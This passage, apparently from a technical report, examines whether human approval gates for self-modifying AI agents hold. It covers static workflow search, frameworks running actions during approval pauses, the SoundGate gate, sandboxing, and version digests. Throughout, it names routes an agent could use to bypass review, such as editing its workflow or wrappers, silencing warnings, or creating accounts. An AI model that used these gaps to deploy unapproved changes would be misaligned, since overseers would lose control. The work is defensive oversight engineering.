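The reviewer approved the first version that the agent deployed. The revise step then changed it, and the agent deployed the changed version without approval. The search missed this because the path contains the review node. A passing result means a review took place sometime before deployment, but the rule requires approval of the version being deployed. The variable v in the formula links the approval to that version.

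### Recording whether the current version is approved

To find the second path, the search has to remember whether the current version has an approval. It can use a two-state automaton like the monitor for prior approval, but one that follows only the current version:

- Every run begins as unapproved.
- Entering propose or revise sets the state to unapproved, because both steps change the version.
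- Taking the edge from review to deploy that carries the reviewer's approval sets the state to approved.
- Entering deploy while unapproved is a violation.

The search now explores pairs of a step and a state, so it treats reaching deploy with approval and reaching it without approval as different places. Computer scientists call this the product of the graph and the automaton. Eight steps and two states give at most 16 pairs, so the search always finishes, even though the agent could loop forever.

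With the edge for urgent repairs still in place, the search finds this witness path:

| Step | State on arrival | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| start | unapproved | nobody has approved anything yet |
| propose | unapproved | the agent writes a new version |
| test | unapproved | tests are not an approval |
| review | unapproved | the reviewer has not decided yet |
| deploy | approved | the agent took the approving edge |
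| monitor | approved | the version has not changed |
| revise | unapproved | the version changes |
| deploy | unapproved | violation |

Replacing the edge from revise to deploy with one from revise to test is better than deleting it, because a repaired version then goes through the tests and the review like any other. With this change, the search reaches only eight pairs, one for each step, and it reaches deploy only in the approved state. Deleting the edge would leave revise with no outgoing edge, as in the original design, which may be why the team added a shortcut.

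For this simple rule, an engineer could also remove the approving edge and run the deletion search from propose and revise as well as from start. The automaton is easier to extend, since a rule that requires two reviewers needs one more state, "approved once". But the automaton has too little memory to represent approvals of older versions. If the agent abandons a revision and returns to a version that a person already approved, the search will report a violation unless the engineer models that step separately. The gate itself doesn't have this problem, because it keeps a list of approved fingerprints.

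*Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) describes the same kind of search for an agent that issues refunds. The refund should not be reachable until the workflow has established that the order exists, that the shop has received the returned item and that the amount is allowed. The analyser considers every state the agent might be in and flags any path that reaches the refund before all three are established. A warning means that the configuration permits such a run, even if none has happened.

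Another way to deal with loops is to forbid them. *GraphFlow* (Morris, Valles and Hosseini Ghomi, 2026), a preprint from the company MedFlow, limits formal proof to diagrams without loops and leaves the others to checks at run time. It treats human decisions as assumptions. The proof system was still under development at the time of writing, and the pilot of 8,728 workflow runs used a prototype without it. The same restriction could apply to a review gate if each version were a separate run that ended with deployment or rejection, and each revision started a new run. The deletion search is enough for such a workflow as long as no step changes the version between review and deployment.

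### Attaching approval to the decision

Suppose the team adds another edge from review to deploy, which the agent may take if the reviewer has not answered within a day. The deletion search does not detect this bypass, because the path still goes through the review step. An automaton that switches to "approved" on entering review does not detect it either. The automaton detects it only if it switches to "approved" on the approving edge, because a version that takes the timeout edge then remains unapproved.

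Agentproof's static search takes its events from nodes. Xavier and colleagues define a human node so that it produces the same event whatever the reviewer decides. Their graph also stores each edge only as a pair of nodes, so an approval edge and a timeout edge between the same two nodes would merge into one.

An engineer can solve both problems by adding a step called "record approval" to the approving branch. Only that branch then produces an approval event, and the timeout edge goes around the new step. The deletion search works again if it deletes "record approval" instead of "review".

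### What Agentproof found in 18 workflows

Agentproof runs six checks on the structure of a workflow. They ask whether:

- the start leads to every exit;
- every reachable step can lead to an exit;
- any step other than an exit is a dead end;
- all edges out of a router are conditional;
- each tool node declares its tools;
- the graph contains a human node.

By default, the last check passes if there is a human node anywhere, so the running example would pass even with both shortcuts in place. The deletion search is an optional variant for which the user supplies a list of sensitive tools.

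The package page for Agentproof shows a workflow that fetches data, waits for human review and then stores the data, with an option called `require_human` switched on. If a developer added an edge directly from fetching to storing, the graph would still contain its review node, and the default check described in the preprint would still pass. To verify a review gate, an operator needs the optional variant of that check.

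Xavier and colleagues tested the tool on 18 workflows they wrote themselves, based on the frameworks' tutorials and known mistakes. Five had structural defects, such as a dead-end step. Ten had no human node.

The reported precision of the human-node check is 0.75, with one false positive. Precision is the share of warnings that are correct, but this calculation excludes findings considered arguable. One false positive and a precision of 0.75 imply three clearly correct warnings, so the other six of the ten warnings must have been arguable. Precision would be 30% if all six were wrong and 90% if all six were right. The check is difficult because a workflow's structure doesn't determine whether it needs a person. An agent that deploys its own successor needs one, while a brainstorming agent may not.

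The researchers acknowledge that the figures do not measure how often real workflows lack a gate, because they designed the collection to include defects.

The checks are fast. The structural checks took about 4 milliseconds on an artificial graph with 1,000 nodes and about 105 milliseconds on one with 5,000. The time grew faster than the graph because two of the checks scan the edges inefficiently. The searches that combined a graph with an automaton were much smaller, covering at most 24 pairs.

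The study also compared static search with random simulation, which involved generating ten random runs of each workflow and checking them against the rules. For the comparable rules, the static search found every violation that the simulation found. It also found a missing human review after an agent drafted an email, which the simulation missed because none of the random runs happened to take that path.

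### Approval in the wrong order

One of Agentproof's sample policies concerns deployment:

**tool:deploy -> F tool:approve**

Xavier and colleagues present this policy as a rule that deployment requires approval, and they trace it to the change-management controls in SOC 2, a set of auditing criteria for service companies. However, F means "eventually", so the policy requires an approval after the deployment.

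The automaton enters a waiting state when a deployment occurs and leaves it when an approval occurs. It reports a violation only if a second deployment occurs while it is in that state. The table compares this rule with the one that requires approval before deployment.

| Events in order | Sample policy | Approval must come first |
|---|---|---|
| approve v1, deploy v1 | passes | passes |
| deploy v1, approve v1 | passes | fails |
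| deploy v1, exit | passes | fails |
| approve v1, deploy v1, restart, deploy v1 | fails | passes |

A team could always deploy first and ask a reviewer afterwards without violating the sample policy, but restarting an approved version would violate it.

The correct rule, "not deploy, unless and until approve", cannot be written in the language. The grammar has a form for "until", but it allows "not" only in rules that forbid an event altogether. It also has no operator for "once", and Xavier and colleagues list the lack of operators that refer to the past as a limitation of the language.

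As a partial workaround, an engineer could tag every event except deployment as "other" and require "other" to hold until an approval occurs. This catches a deployment before the first approval, but that approval satisfies the requirement permanently. Adding the sample policy with AND would also require an approval between any two deployments, which catches the urgent edge in the running example. The combination would still miss an edit made between approval and deployment. The tags may also work only for monitoring a running agent, because the static search derives its events from each node's kind and tools.

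The language can also specify chains, such as propose, then approve, then deploy. A second proposal before the chain is complete counts as a violation, so the analysis would raise an alarm whenever a reviewer rejected a change and the agent proposed again.

The researchers report that all 15 of their sample policies fit the language and that none needs operators about the past. The deployment policy fits only because it has the order reversed. An engineer can avoid this problem by writing the two-state automaton directly. The researchers acknowledge that the same team designed the language and wrote the policies, so requirements that did not fit were unlikely to come up.

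### Faults that the shape of the graph does not show

*Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on real faults. It collects 861 reports from the public issue trackers of 13 frameworks and classifies 783 of them as workflow bugs, meaning faults in how a workflow connects and coordinates its steps.

About a quarter of the bugs, such as a route to a step that doesn't exist, were visible in the shape of the graph. The rest depended on how the steps behave. For example, when two parallel steps write to the same field, the field's merge rule determines whether one result overwrites the other, and a diagram of nodes and edges doesn't show that rule.

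Their analyser, APSIS, therefore adds behavioural labels to the graph, such as which inputs are mandatory, what role a step has and how shared fields merge. It then compares the graph with 12 patterns of known faults. The researchers tested it on 135 bugs, each with a faulty and a repaired version of the workflow:

| Method | Faulty workflows flagged | Repaired workflows wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
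| APSIS | 84% | 8% |
| The frameworks' own validators | 0% | 0% |
| CodeQL, a general code analyser | 7% | 3% |
| Three language models as judges | 77–88% | 49–67% |

APSIS's warnings were correct 91% of the time. It found only 50% of the bugs when it used the structural patterns alone. A typical workflow took 0.7 seconds, so an operator could run the analysis on every proposed change. The language models found about as many faults, but they also falsely flagged about half or more of the repaired workflows, so a reviewer would have little reason to trust their warnings.

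The 84% recall covers only faults that static analysis could in principle detect, because Chen and colleagues counted a report as a workflow bug only if the fault left a visible difference in the static graph. The share of all faults detected is unknown. They also derived their fault categories from 31 of their collected reports and drew the benchmark from the same collection.

One of the six categories covers steps that exceed their role and human checkpoints in the wrong order. One of its published patterns matches two checkpoints in a row with no router between them, which forces people through approvals that should be conditional. The other matches a checkpoint that comes before any agent has produced work to review. Both patterns apply only to visual builders, where developers draw the workflow on a screen.

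None of the 12 patterns checks whether a sensitive step can be reached without approval. A developer could add one, but it would need to check whether any path avoids the review. One existing pattern checks whether a router lies on some path between two checkpoints. The running example would pass a similar pattern for reviewers, because one of its paths to deployment includes the review.

Chen and colleagues also ran APSIS on more than 40 open-source projects and found 36 previously unknown bugs in 21 repositories. The maintainers fixed 33 and confirmed the other three. In one project, the workflow returned its final refinement without passing it to the reviewer, which is the same fault as the edge from revise to deploy. The researchers do not specify whether that reviewer was a person or a model. In another project, several runs shared one slot for their identifiers, so an approval could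 resume the wrong run when runs overlapped.

### What the search misses

The search can miss effects inside a step because it treats each node as a single action with a label. If the script behind the test step copies the candidate into the live installation, the deployment happens inside test, and no edge in the graph represents it. Barke and Murali give the example of an email agent whose rules cover only reading and sending messages. If the agent leaks a password between the two, it breaks none of the rules. They suggest forbidding every action the designer has not explicitly allowed.

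An analyser has to read the code of a step's tools to see what happens inside the step. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) mentions work by Adam et al. that summarizes the effects of tools and checks whether they run in a sandbox. The tool in *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (2026) searched 67 repositories for security-sensitive operations and found evidence of a possible guard for 3,075 of the candidates (12.88%). Some of the rest are harmless, and others may have guards that the tool did not connect with them. An operator can also give only the deploy step the credentials for changing the live installation, so that a deployment hidden inside the test step will fail.

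Agentproof's extractor for LangGraph labels a step as human if its name contains "human". It would label a real review step called "sign_off" as a language-model step, and the deletion search would raise a false alarm. The opposite error is more dangerous. If a language-model step is named "humanize_text", the search may delete it as though it were a reviewer and miss any bypass that runs through it.

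Xavier and colleagues tested their extractors on 27 small examples. The extractors found every node and edge, but labelling human steps was the main source of error. The researchers plan to identify these steps by LangGraph's own interruption markers instead of by their names.

The search treats every conditional edge as possible, so it will report the edge from test to deploy even if that edge depends on a setting that is always off. Xavier and colleagues did not measure how often this produces false alarms. For a review gate, the warning is still useful because somebody could turn the setting on, so deleting the edge is safer than relying on the setting to stay off.

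When an analyser cannot determine whether an edge or an approval exists, it should treat the edge as present and the approval as absent. APSIS takes this approach for edges, treating any it cannot resolve as unsafe.

**Agents without a fixed workflow.** Wang and colleagues analyze only programs built with agent frameworks and exclude products such as Claude Code and OpenClaw. In a graph search, an agent that can run any command on a computer is a single node that can do almost anything, so there is little to examine. The review gate has to depend on permissions and credentials instead.

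### Repeating the analysis after every change

If the tool finds no path around the review step, that result applies only to the graph it examined. Some frameworks let a workflow add agents or change its transitions while it runs, and Xavier and colleagues warn that their guarantees may then no longer hold. They propose analysing the new graph or preventing changes to the workflow during a run.

A self-modifying agent's workflow graph changes during normal operation. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) describes a workflow as a set of stages, the dependencies between them, and the instructions and operations assigned to each stage. An update may affect any of these. It can give the test step a new script without changing the graph's nodes or edges, so the analysis is still needed when the diagram is unchanged.

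The same work proposes measuring a stage's contribution by comparing the agent's performance with and without that stage. This is reasonable for most stages, but if the score counts only completed tasks, the review step could appear to add nothing but delay. This is another reason to keep the review step out of the workflow that the agent may edit.

A service outside the agent has to analyse each candidate before it reaches the reviewer. The service builds the candidate's graph, runs the combined search and rejects the candidate if it finds a violation. Otherwise it sends the reviewer the result with a list of the steps and edges the candidate adds or removes.

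Xavier and colleagues divide trust in a similar way. In their threat model, an attacker may edit the workflow files but cannot alter the extractor, the checker or the pipeline that runs them. A self-modifying agent needs to be under the same limits. The researchers have not tested whether a skilled attacker could design a workflow that evades all six checks. Operators also need to test the checker itself.

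Some features that help human developers would weaken this separation if the agent writes the workflow:

- **Labels in the code.** Xavier and colleagues consider an explicit annotation the most reliable way to identify a human step. But an agent that writes the workflow also writes its annotations. The operator should keep the list of genuine review steps and approving edges outside the agent's reach.
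- **Comments that silence warnings.** The researchers suggest letting developers mark intentional exceptions with a comment in the code. In a self-modifying system, the agent could add such a comment, so the exceptions should be stored with the checker.
- **Building the graph by running the code.** The LangGraph example on the package page for Agentproof builds the workflow in the same program that then checks it. The candidate's code would therefore run next to the checker before anyone had approved it. The service should build the graph in an isolated process. The live system should then load that same graph, because code that builds its workflow afresh might build a different one.

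If an agent's workflow changes while a run is waiting for approval, the run could resume along edges that did not exist when it paused. Chen and colleagues found a similar bug in a program that resumed from a checkpoint saved by a differently shaped graph. The operator can either cancel waiting runs whenever the workflow changes or let each run finish under the workflow in which it began.

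## Experiments on whether an approval pause really stops actions

Cancelling a waiting run helps only if everything in the run stops. A workflow graph shows which steps may follow which, but not what else is running while one step waits. Agent frameworks run branches in parallel, repeat steps after a pause and hand slow work to background threads. A workflow whose graph looks correct may therefore deploy a version while the reviewer is still reading the change.

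Sajjad Khan tested six open-source frameworks for such faults in *Stop Means Stop*, a single-author preprint from July 2026. He also built an external gate to repair them.

### Four conditions for a working stop

Khan sets out what an operator would expect from a stop as four conditions:

- While a run is paused for approval, none of its gated actions takes effect.
- An action that the reviewer rejects never takes effect.
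- Each action takes effect at most once, even if the run pauses and resumes.
- After the operator sees that a run has been cancelled or has timed out, nothing more from it takes effect.

An action takes effect when the tool can no longer take it back, such as when it hands over an email for delivery. A self-modification takes effect when the new version starts to act, not while it is being built or tested.

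The frameworks don't formally guarantee these conditions. Khan infers them from the functions' names and documentation. LangGraph's documentation describes pausing "graph execution" rather than one branch of it. A failed test therefore means that a pause does less than an operator would expect, whether or not the framework's developers consider it a bug.

### Small test programs without a model

Each test program was the smallest workflow that could reveal one fault. Ordinary functions replaced the language model, so the results depended only on the framework. Every action added a line to a log, which showed when it happened and how often. Khan decided in advance what would count as a failure and got the same results in at least three separate environments.

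| Framework | Does a parallel action run during the pause? | Does a finished action repeat after the pause? | Can an action take effect after cancellation? | Can an action take effect after a timeout? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Yes | Yes | Yes, on a worker thread | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes, on a worker thread | No |
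| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes, on a worker thread | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes, on a worker thread | No |
| CrewAI | No gate to test | Not tested | Yes | The action finishes first, then the timeout appears |

CrewAI asks for human feedback only after a tool has run, so it has no pre-action pause for a parallel action to bypass. For the same reason, its built-in review is unsuitable as a gate for deployments.

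The other five all let a parallel action run during the pause, because the gate suspended only its own branch. The Python and JavaScript versions of LangGraph share a design, so the five cover four different ways of scheduling work. The fault is therefore not limited to one scheduler.

### A deployment beside the review

Suppose the team that runs the eight-step agent tries to save time by having the workflow start the review and the deployment together once the tests pass. The team expects the review's pause to hold back the deployment. In LangGraph, the new version would go live before the reviewer opened the request, and a rejection would come too late to stop it.

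The deletion search from the static analysis would catch this mistake, because an edge leads from the test step to the deployment without passing through the review. It would miss the same mistake in an agent that chooses its own tool calls, because the model may call "request review" and "deploy" in the same turn, and no diagram shows the order of those calls.

Khan generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows to find out exactly when the fault occurs. Each had three to eight steps, one approval gate and one to three actions. LangGraph works in rounds, running all the steps that are ready and waiting for them to finish before it starts the next round.

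| Position of the action | Actions that ran during the pause |
|---|---|
| Parallel to the gate, in the same round | 577 of 577 |
| Parallel to the gate, in a later round | 0 of 331 |
| Behind the gate | 0 of 363 |

A faster reviewer would not help, because the parallel action finishes before the framework returns control to any program that could deliver the reviewer's decision. In a separate test, Khan varied the pause from zero to two seconds, and the action ran during the pause in all 20 repetitions at every length. He also replaced the log entry with a real web request, which reached its destination about half a second before the test program sent its scripted rejection.

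LangGraph stops scheduling new rounds during a pause, so the 331 actions in later rounds don't run while the reviewer decides. But an action on a parallel branch doesn't depend on the decision, so it could go ahead once the run resumes, even if the reviewer said no.

In a fixed workflow, the right repair is to put any action that needs to wait after the gate, where all 363 actions did wait. The deployment step should therefore follow the approving edge. This doesn't help if a model decides which tools to call together, or if the agent can edit its own workflow.

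### Resuming, cancelling and timing out

When a paused LangGraph run resumes, the framework reruns the interrupted step from the beginning. If the step performed an action before the approval pause, the action happens twice. LangGraph's documentation mentions this behaviour, but a developer can easily overlook it.

For example, a review step might install the candidate on a preview server and then wait for the reviewer. When the reviewer answers, the step installs the candidate again. A step that deploys an approved version and then pauses for a second question is more dangerous, because it deploys that version again when it resumes, possibly over a newer one.

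LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework and the OpenAI Agents SDK avoid this problem by saving completed work and restoring it after the pause. But saving can fail. Khan reported to LangGraph's developers that a crash during saving made a completed step run again on one computer but not on another. Several other developers reproduced the duplicated action.

Whether cancelling a run stops a tool depends on how the tool does its work. Python can interrupt an asynchronous function when it waits for something, but it can't interrupt a worker thread, a separate line of execution that programs use for slow operations. If a deployment runs in a worker thread, an operator may cancel it, see the run end, and find the new version live a moment later. In LangGraph.js, even asynchronous code kept running after cancellation, because JavaScript can't interrupt a promise, its standard object for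 unfinished work.

The frameworks differed most on timeouts. The tested versions of LangGraph for Python and Microsoft Agent Framework have no built-in time limit for a run, so Khan used the programming language's own deadline. In both, the action took effect after the program had reported a timeout. CrewAI kept the caller waiting past the deadline and reported the timeout only after the action had taken effect. The OpenAI Agents SDK rejected a time limit on a tool that it couldn't interrupt, which is probably the best response because the developer learns of the problem before anything runs.

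One possible remedy is to move the agent to a durable-execution engine, which records each completed step so that a workflow can continue after a crash. Khan ran the same four kinds of test on Temporal, a widely used engine of this type. Temporal did not repeat a completed action, even after he shut down the program and forced a new one to replay the workflow's whole history. But a parallel action still ran while the workflow was waiting for a decision, a tool that never checked for cancellation finished its work anyway, and another tool took effect after its deadline.

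These results are consistent with Temporal's documentation, which describes its cancellation and timeout behaviour and doesn't suggest that waiting in one branch pauses the others. But they mean that a team can't get a working review gate just by switching to a more reliable engine.

### How often models trigger the fault

In an agent that chooses its own tools, the fault can occur only when the model requests an action that requires approval together with at least one harmless call. Khan gave five models ten tasks, 100 times each, and counted the plans that did this. He then connected four models to LangGraph and ran them on the three tasks most likely to produce such plans.

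| Model | Runs with a triggering plan, all ten tasks | Actions that ran during the pause, three selected tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% | 133 of 300 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8% | 56 of 300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | 26 of 300 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek (two versions) | 0% | 0 of 300 |

The percentages count only runs in which the model called the tool that required approval. Those for Llama, Gemini and DeepSeek come from a second round of measurements. In the first round, Khan reached all the models through one shared service, and these three almost never produced the plan. They also never combined two harmless calls in 90 attempts, so the low rates did not indicate caution. He repeated the measurement through other providers, using newer versions of Gemini and DeepSeek.

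In 215 of the 1,200 LangGraph runs, an action went through during the pause. This happened with every triggering plan, but that follows almost directly from Khan's workflow, which put the pause on one branch and the action on another. How often models produce such a plan is more informative, and it varies greatly by task. GPT-4o produced one in 75% of runs on one clean-up task and in none on a transfer task where Claude did so in 34%.

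On tasks that Khan had not written himself, the models behaved more cautiously. He recorded 431 turns in which GPT-4o or Claude used tools on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. The models often read several things at once but mostly made changes one at a time. None of the 71 batches with a gated action also contained a harmless read. GPT-4o included two or more changes in 9 of its 52 gated batches, while Claude never did.

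The task seems to matter more than the model's caution. When Khan gave GPT-4o five tasks that each called for two actions, such as deploying software and notifying a team, it requested both in a single turn in all 500 runs. He chose these tasks because they had two parts, so the result doesn't show how often this happens in typical tasks. A review and a deployment also differ from those pairs because the deployment depends on the review. A capable model should recognize this, but the framework doesn't enforce the order.

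Khan also searched the frameworks' public issue trackers and found 13 reports of related failures. Six concerned repeated work after a pause, two concerned cancellation, and five concerned mix-ups between simultaneous pauses. None described an action that took effect while a person was still deciding. Such cases may go unnoticed, but the evidence for them comes from experiments, not incidents.

### An external gate that holds actions

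Khan argues that if a framework runs branches in parallel and a pause stops only its own branch, there are three possible outcomes: the other branches wait too, which gives up the parallelism; their actions go through despite the pause; or each action needs permission from a component that the framework's scheduler doesn't control. His fix, SoundGate, takes the third approach. It runs as a separate program, and a short wrapper around each tool requests permission from it before the tool acts.

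A request contains an identifier for the run, a key that names the action, and a flag that shows whether the action needs approval. For a deployment, the key could be the word "deploy" followed by the candidate's artifact digest. SoundGate handles the request in this order:

1. If someone has cancelled the run, it refuses.
2. If it has already released this action in this run, it refuses the request as a duplicate.
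3. If the reviewer has already rejected the action, it refuses.
4. If the action needs approval, it holds the request until the reviewer decides.
5. Otherwise, it releases the action.

An approval releases a held action only if the run is still active. A rejection is permanent for that key in that run. Cancelling a run drops all its held actions and blocks new ones, so any later permission request from a leftover thread is refused. The framework may still schedule steps in the wrong order or repeat them, but an action without a release doesn't happen.

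SoundGate holds only the action, so the agent can go on reading files or running tests while the reviewer decides. If the gate is unreachable, the wrapper blocks the action. The gate sets no deadline for the reviewer, but an operator can add a small program that rejects a request after a set time. Rejecting on timeout is safe, unlike a timeout edge that deploys a version when nobody has answered.

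If a team rolls back from a version and later tries to redeploy it in the same run, SoundGate will refuse the second deployment because of its rule against duplicates. The team needs a new run or a new key, and whoever creates it must make sure the approval still applies.

In SoundGate, the wrapper supplies the approval flag, and Khan assumes that it does so correctly. A self-modifying agent that can edit its own tools could turn the flag off, so a deployment gate should ignore the flag and require approval for every new version.

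Khan connected SoundGate to all six frameworks. It blocked every fault he had found in them and still let through actions that a reviewer had approved. When he repeated the 1,200 LangGraph runs with the gate in place, no action took effect during a pause. SoundGate also worked with Temporal without modification.

### What Khan proved and what he tested

The proofs cover a mathematical model of SoundGate's decision logic, not the running program. Khan used the verification tool Verus to prove that the model obeys its rules when requests arrive one at a time. A model checker then explored every possible order of simultaneous requests in small systems, the largest with about 75 million states, and found no violation. A third tool extended the proof to any number of runs and keys.

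Khan tested whether the model matched the actual program, which he wrote in Rust, by sending the same 12 million random operations to both and comparing the results after each one. The results never differed. For a small system with two runs and two keys, he compared all 14,580 possible transitions. He also used a tool called Loom to run the real code under every possible ordering of two threads in three short scenarios. These are all tests, so they may miss a fault that the chosen operations never trigger. The system also still depends on the operating system, Rust's standard library and the disk working correctly.

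The work did find two real mistakes. In an early version, a tool could repeat a request for an action that was already on hold, with the approval flag turned off, and the gate would release it. The original request stayed in the queue, so a later approval could release the action a second time. The second mistake let the gate record a rejection for an action it had already released. Khan fixed both. The first mistake was a bypass path inside the gate itself, even though the gate had only a small amount of code. This supports Anderson's demand that a reference monitor be small enough to analyse completely.

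SoundGate took about 53 microseconds to handle a request on a workstation when it kept its records in memory. When it wrote each decision to disk before replying, so that a crash could not erase it, a request typically took between 7 and 11 milliseconds. Either delay is negligible for a deployment that waits minutes or hours for a person to decide.

In 20 τ-bench conversations with automatic approval, the gate released all 20 legitimate changes and added about a millisecond to each. The sample is too small to show that the gate never affects an agent's success.

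The wrapper is 22 lines of Python. According to Khan, finding every tool in a real system that needs one takes more work.

### One unguarded path is enough

SoundGate's guarantee covers only actions routed through the gate. If a developer forgets to wrap a tool, that tool runs without approval and the gate has no record of it. The operator therefore has to ensure that every action goes through the gate (complete mediation), which no proof about the gate's logic can do.

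An agent that can edit its own tools could also remove a wrapper, so the barrier itself has to be outside the agent.

Khan used Linux for this purpose. In one arrangement, the tools run in an isolated network where they can reach only the gate. In another, the kernel blocks connections to every address except the gate's. When he ran the five Python frameworks in the isolated network, the gate still worked, and the kernel refused connections from a tool without a wrapper, so forgetting a wrapper causes a visible error instead of letting the tool bypass the gate unnoticed.

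Blocking the network is enough to stop emails and payments, but a deployment may only require changing a prompt file on the same computer, which neither network arrangement prevents. Khan therefore also tested restrictions on files. With a Linux feature called Landlock, a tool could write to its own working directory but not to a shared location. For a review gate, only the program that carries out approved deployments, and not the agent, should have permission to write where the live agent's code, prompts and tool definitions are stored.

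### Other places to put the check

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, which adds checks to the places in a framework's code where the agent calls a tool. FORGE suspends each call, compares it with written rules, and permits or blocks it. One sample rule blocks a protected operation if no approval is present.

FORGE also records which events could have influenced which others. Before checking a call, it waits until this record includes everything the call depends on, to avoid using outdated information. A rule can require that an approval be among the events that led to the call. A deployment that runs in parallel with its review has no such approval, so FORGE would block it. Unlike SoundGate, FORGE wouldn't hold the request for a later decision, so the agent would have to try again.

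The median check took less than a millisecond on τ²-Bench, a successor to τ-bench. Palumbo and colleagues state that their guarantee holds only if FORGE intercepts every relevant action and has an accurate record of events. The first condition could fail if the agent can edit its harness, because FORGE inserts its checks there.

**At the edge of a virtual machine.** *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) runs the whole agent in a small virtual machine and checks its actions from outside. When the agent changes a file in its working directory, the change goes into a separate layer that only the agent can see, and the real file stays the same until the monitor releases the change. Network requests pass through a proxy that can hold them back. The same check therefore applies whether the agent acts through a tool call or a script it wrote itself.

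The agent can keep working as if the change had been approved, which gives the reviewer more evidence to judge it by. If a new startup script tries to send a password elsewhere, for example, the reviewer can see this before accepting the script. The prototype can keep only one group of unapproved changes open at a time, so an agent waiting for a slow human reviewer would soon have to stop.

Hempel and colleagues give three guarantees:

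- Every outside effect passes the monitor.
- No effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it.
- A refused effect never becomes visible outside.

These guarantees hold even if the agent is hostile, but they assume that the agent has no other channels to the outside, the host computer and the monitor work correctly, and the model provider doesn't help an attacker. The check adds about 1.9 milliseconds to a file operation and 1.2 to a network request.

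To use Kairos as a review gate, an operator would have to keep the agent's tools in the monitored directory and have a person review every change to them. Kairos doesn't monitor the part of the virtual machine that holds the agent's installed tools, so an agent could change them without review. The monitor also releases some effects automatically and by default sends uncertain cases to a language model, although a person can take that role.

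If the live agent runs in the cloud, the operator can withhold the credentials that a deployment needs. In *Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026), only a broker can obtain them. The agent presents a signed certificate that specifies the approved operation, its target and its exact parameters. The broker checks the signature, compares the request with the certificate and confirms that the target system hasn't changed too much since the approval. It then creates a temporary credential limited to that operation and uses it to perform the operation.

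Each certificate works only once, because the broker records its number in a database before acting and the database rejects duplicates. The company preprint *From Intent to Execution Grant* reports a test of a similar rule in which 32 simultaneous attempts to use one permission produced exactly one execution in each of 100 trials. That test used a store in one computer's memory, which is easier to get right than a store shared by several servers.

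A crash is harder to handle, because the broker may be unable to determine whether the deployment happened. He and Yu treat the certificate as used unless the broker can prove that nothing changed. The agent may therefore need a second approval for a version that never went live, which is a reasonable tradeoff for avoiding a double deployment.

The broker also refuses to act if it can't check whether someone has withdrawn the approval. It checks a counter every five seconds, so a withdrawn approval could remain usable for a few seconds. Raising the counter cancels all outstanding certificates.

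In He and Yu's system, software issues the certificates after an automated assessment. The operator would have to also require a reviewer's signature to turn the broker into a human review gate. The cloud provider must also reject deployments from every identity except the broker and the temporary identities the broker creates. He and Yu leave emergency accounts outside this path, and these have their own login and audit. The agent must not have access to those accounts or to the account that sets the cloud permissions.

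## Keeping an approval tied to the exact version

A gate that holds back every deployment must still check that the waiting version is the one the reviewer approved. Matching the name is not enough, as the edited "login-fix" showed, and neither is matching the code alone, because the approval also has to cover the agent's prompts, tools, settings and model.

### One fingerprint for the whole agent

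Engineers can do this with a manifest, a list of the agent's parts with an artifact digest for each. Hashing the list gives one digest for the whole agent:

**m = H( H(code), H(prompts), H(tools), H(configuration), model version )**

A fingerprint function computes a digest from a list of the version's parts, so changing any part changes the digest. The reviewer signs this digest, and the gate recomputes it from the files it is about to install. If the two digests differ, the gate refuses to install the files. The list needs a fixed order and format because the same contents could otherwise produce different digests.

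*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) describes a certificate of this kind. It lists the model's provider and version and contains a hash of the agent's skills. The agent has access only while the hash computed at run time matches the certified one. For closed-source tools, the hash covers only the public name, version and interface, so a supplier could change the code without changing the hash. A model that runs on a provider's servers raises the same problem, because the operator can record its version but can't hash its weights.

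The certificate also leaves out the agent's memories, which is reasonable for ordinary notes but not for memories that work as instructions. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that stores untrusted tool output as a reusable rule. The manifest should include such rules.

Even a complete digest identifies only the agent's components, and an agent can gain new powers without any of them changing. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) points out that a tool call can create a new account or credential while the list of tools stays the same. The operator therefore also has to control what an approved version may do.

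### How ordinary software deployment does it

Software teams have a similar problem when someone changes a program after its review. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a public specification for protecting software on its way from author to user. SLSA's *Source* requirements distinguish a revision, which is a fixed snapshot of the files and their history, from a name that points to it, such as "main" or "latest". A name can later point to a different revision, so an approval should refer to the revision's own identifier.

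At the highest of SLSA's four levels, two trusted persons must agree to every change to a protected branch, a line of development that people can change only under set rules. The author may be one of the two, but SLSA defines a trusted person as a human, so two people must review any change written by an agent.

An approval applies only to the final revision, and any edit made during the review also needs review. An earlier SLSA page recommended cancelling approvals whenever someone modifies the change, but didn't require it because the loss of productivity seemed too great. That loss is easier to justify for a self-modifying agent, because the agent can produce another edit seconds after the reviewer signs.

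An approval also applies only to one context, such as one branch of one repository. Moving reviewed content elsewhere requires another review. For example, a prompt approved for an agent in a test environment needs another review before an agent that handles payments can use it.

Provenance records add evidence of how a version was produced. Under SLSA, the system that hosts the code creates a tamper-resistant record of each change as it happens, including who made it and which rules were in force. The in-toto framework, which Torres-Arias and colleagues presented in 2019, covers the whole production chain. The project's owner signs a list of the steps and who may perform each one. Whoever performs a step signs a record of the digests of its input and output files. If someone packages files that differ from the ones that passed the tests, the digests don't match.

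The last safeguard is an admission check on the computer that will run the software. It computes the package's digest, checks for valid signatures and records for that digest, and blocks the package from starting without them. A review gate can enforce its rule here by requiring a reviewer's signature on m.

These schemes have some openings that matter more when the author is an agent:

- **Exempt programs.** SLSA lets an organization give a "trusted robot" a permanent exception from review, on the condition that nobody can influence the robot's code unilaterally. A self-modifying agent with this exception could merge changes to its own code and would break the condition at once.
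- **Several accounts, one controller.** SLSA lists the threat of one person who approves their own change from a second account. An agent that can create accounts or start other agents poses the same threat.
- **Many copies.** An admission check asks whether a version may run. It doesn't limit how many approved versions run at once or what they can do together.

### Two approved successors and six failures

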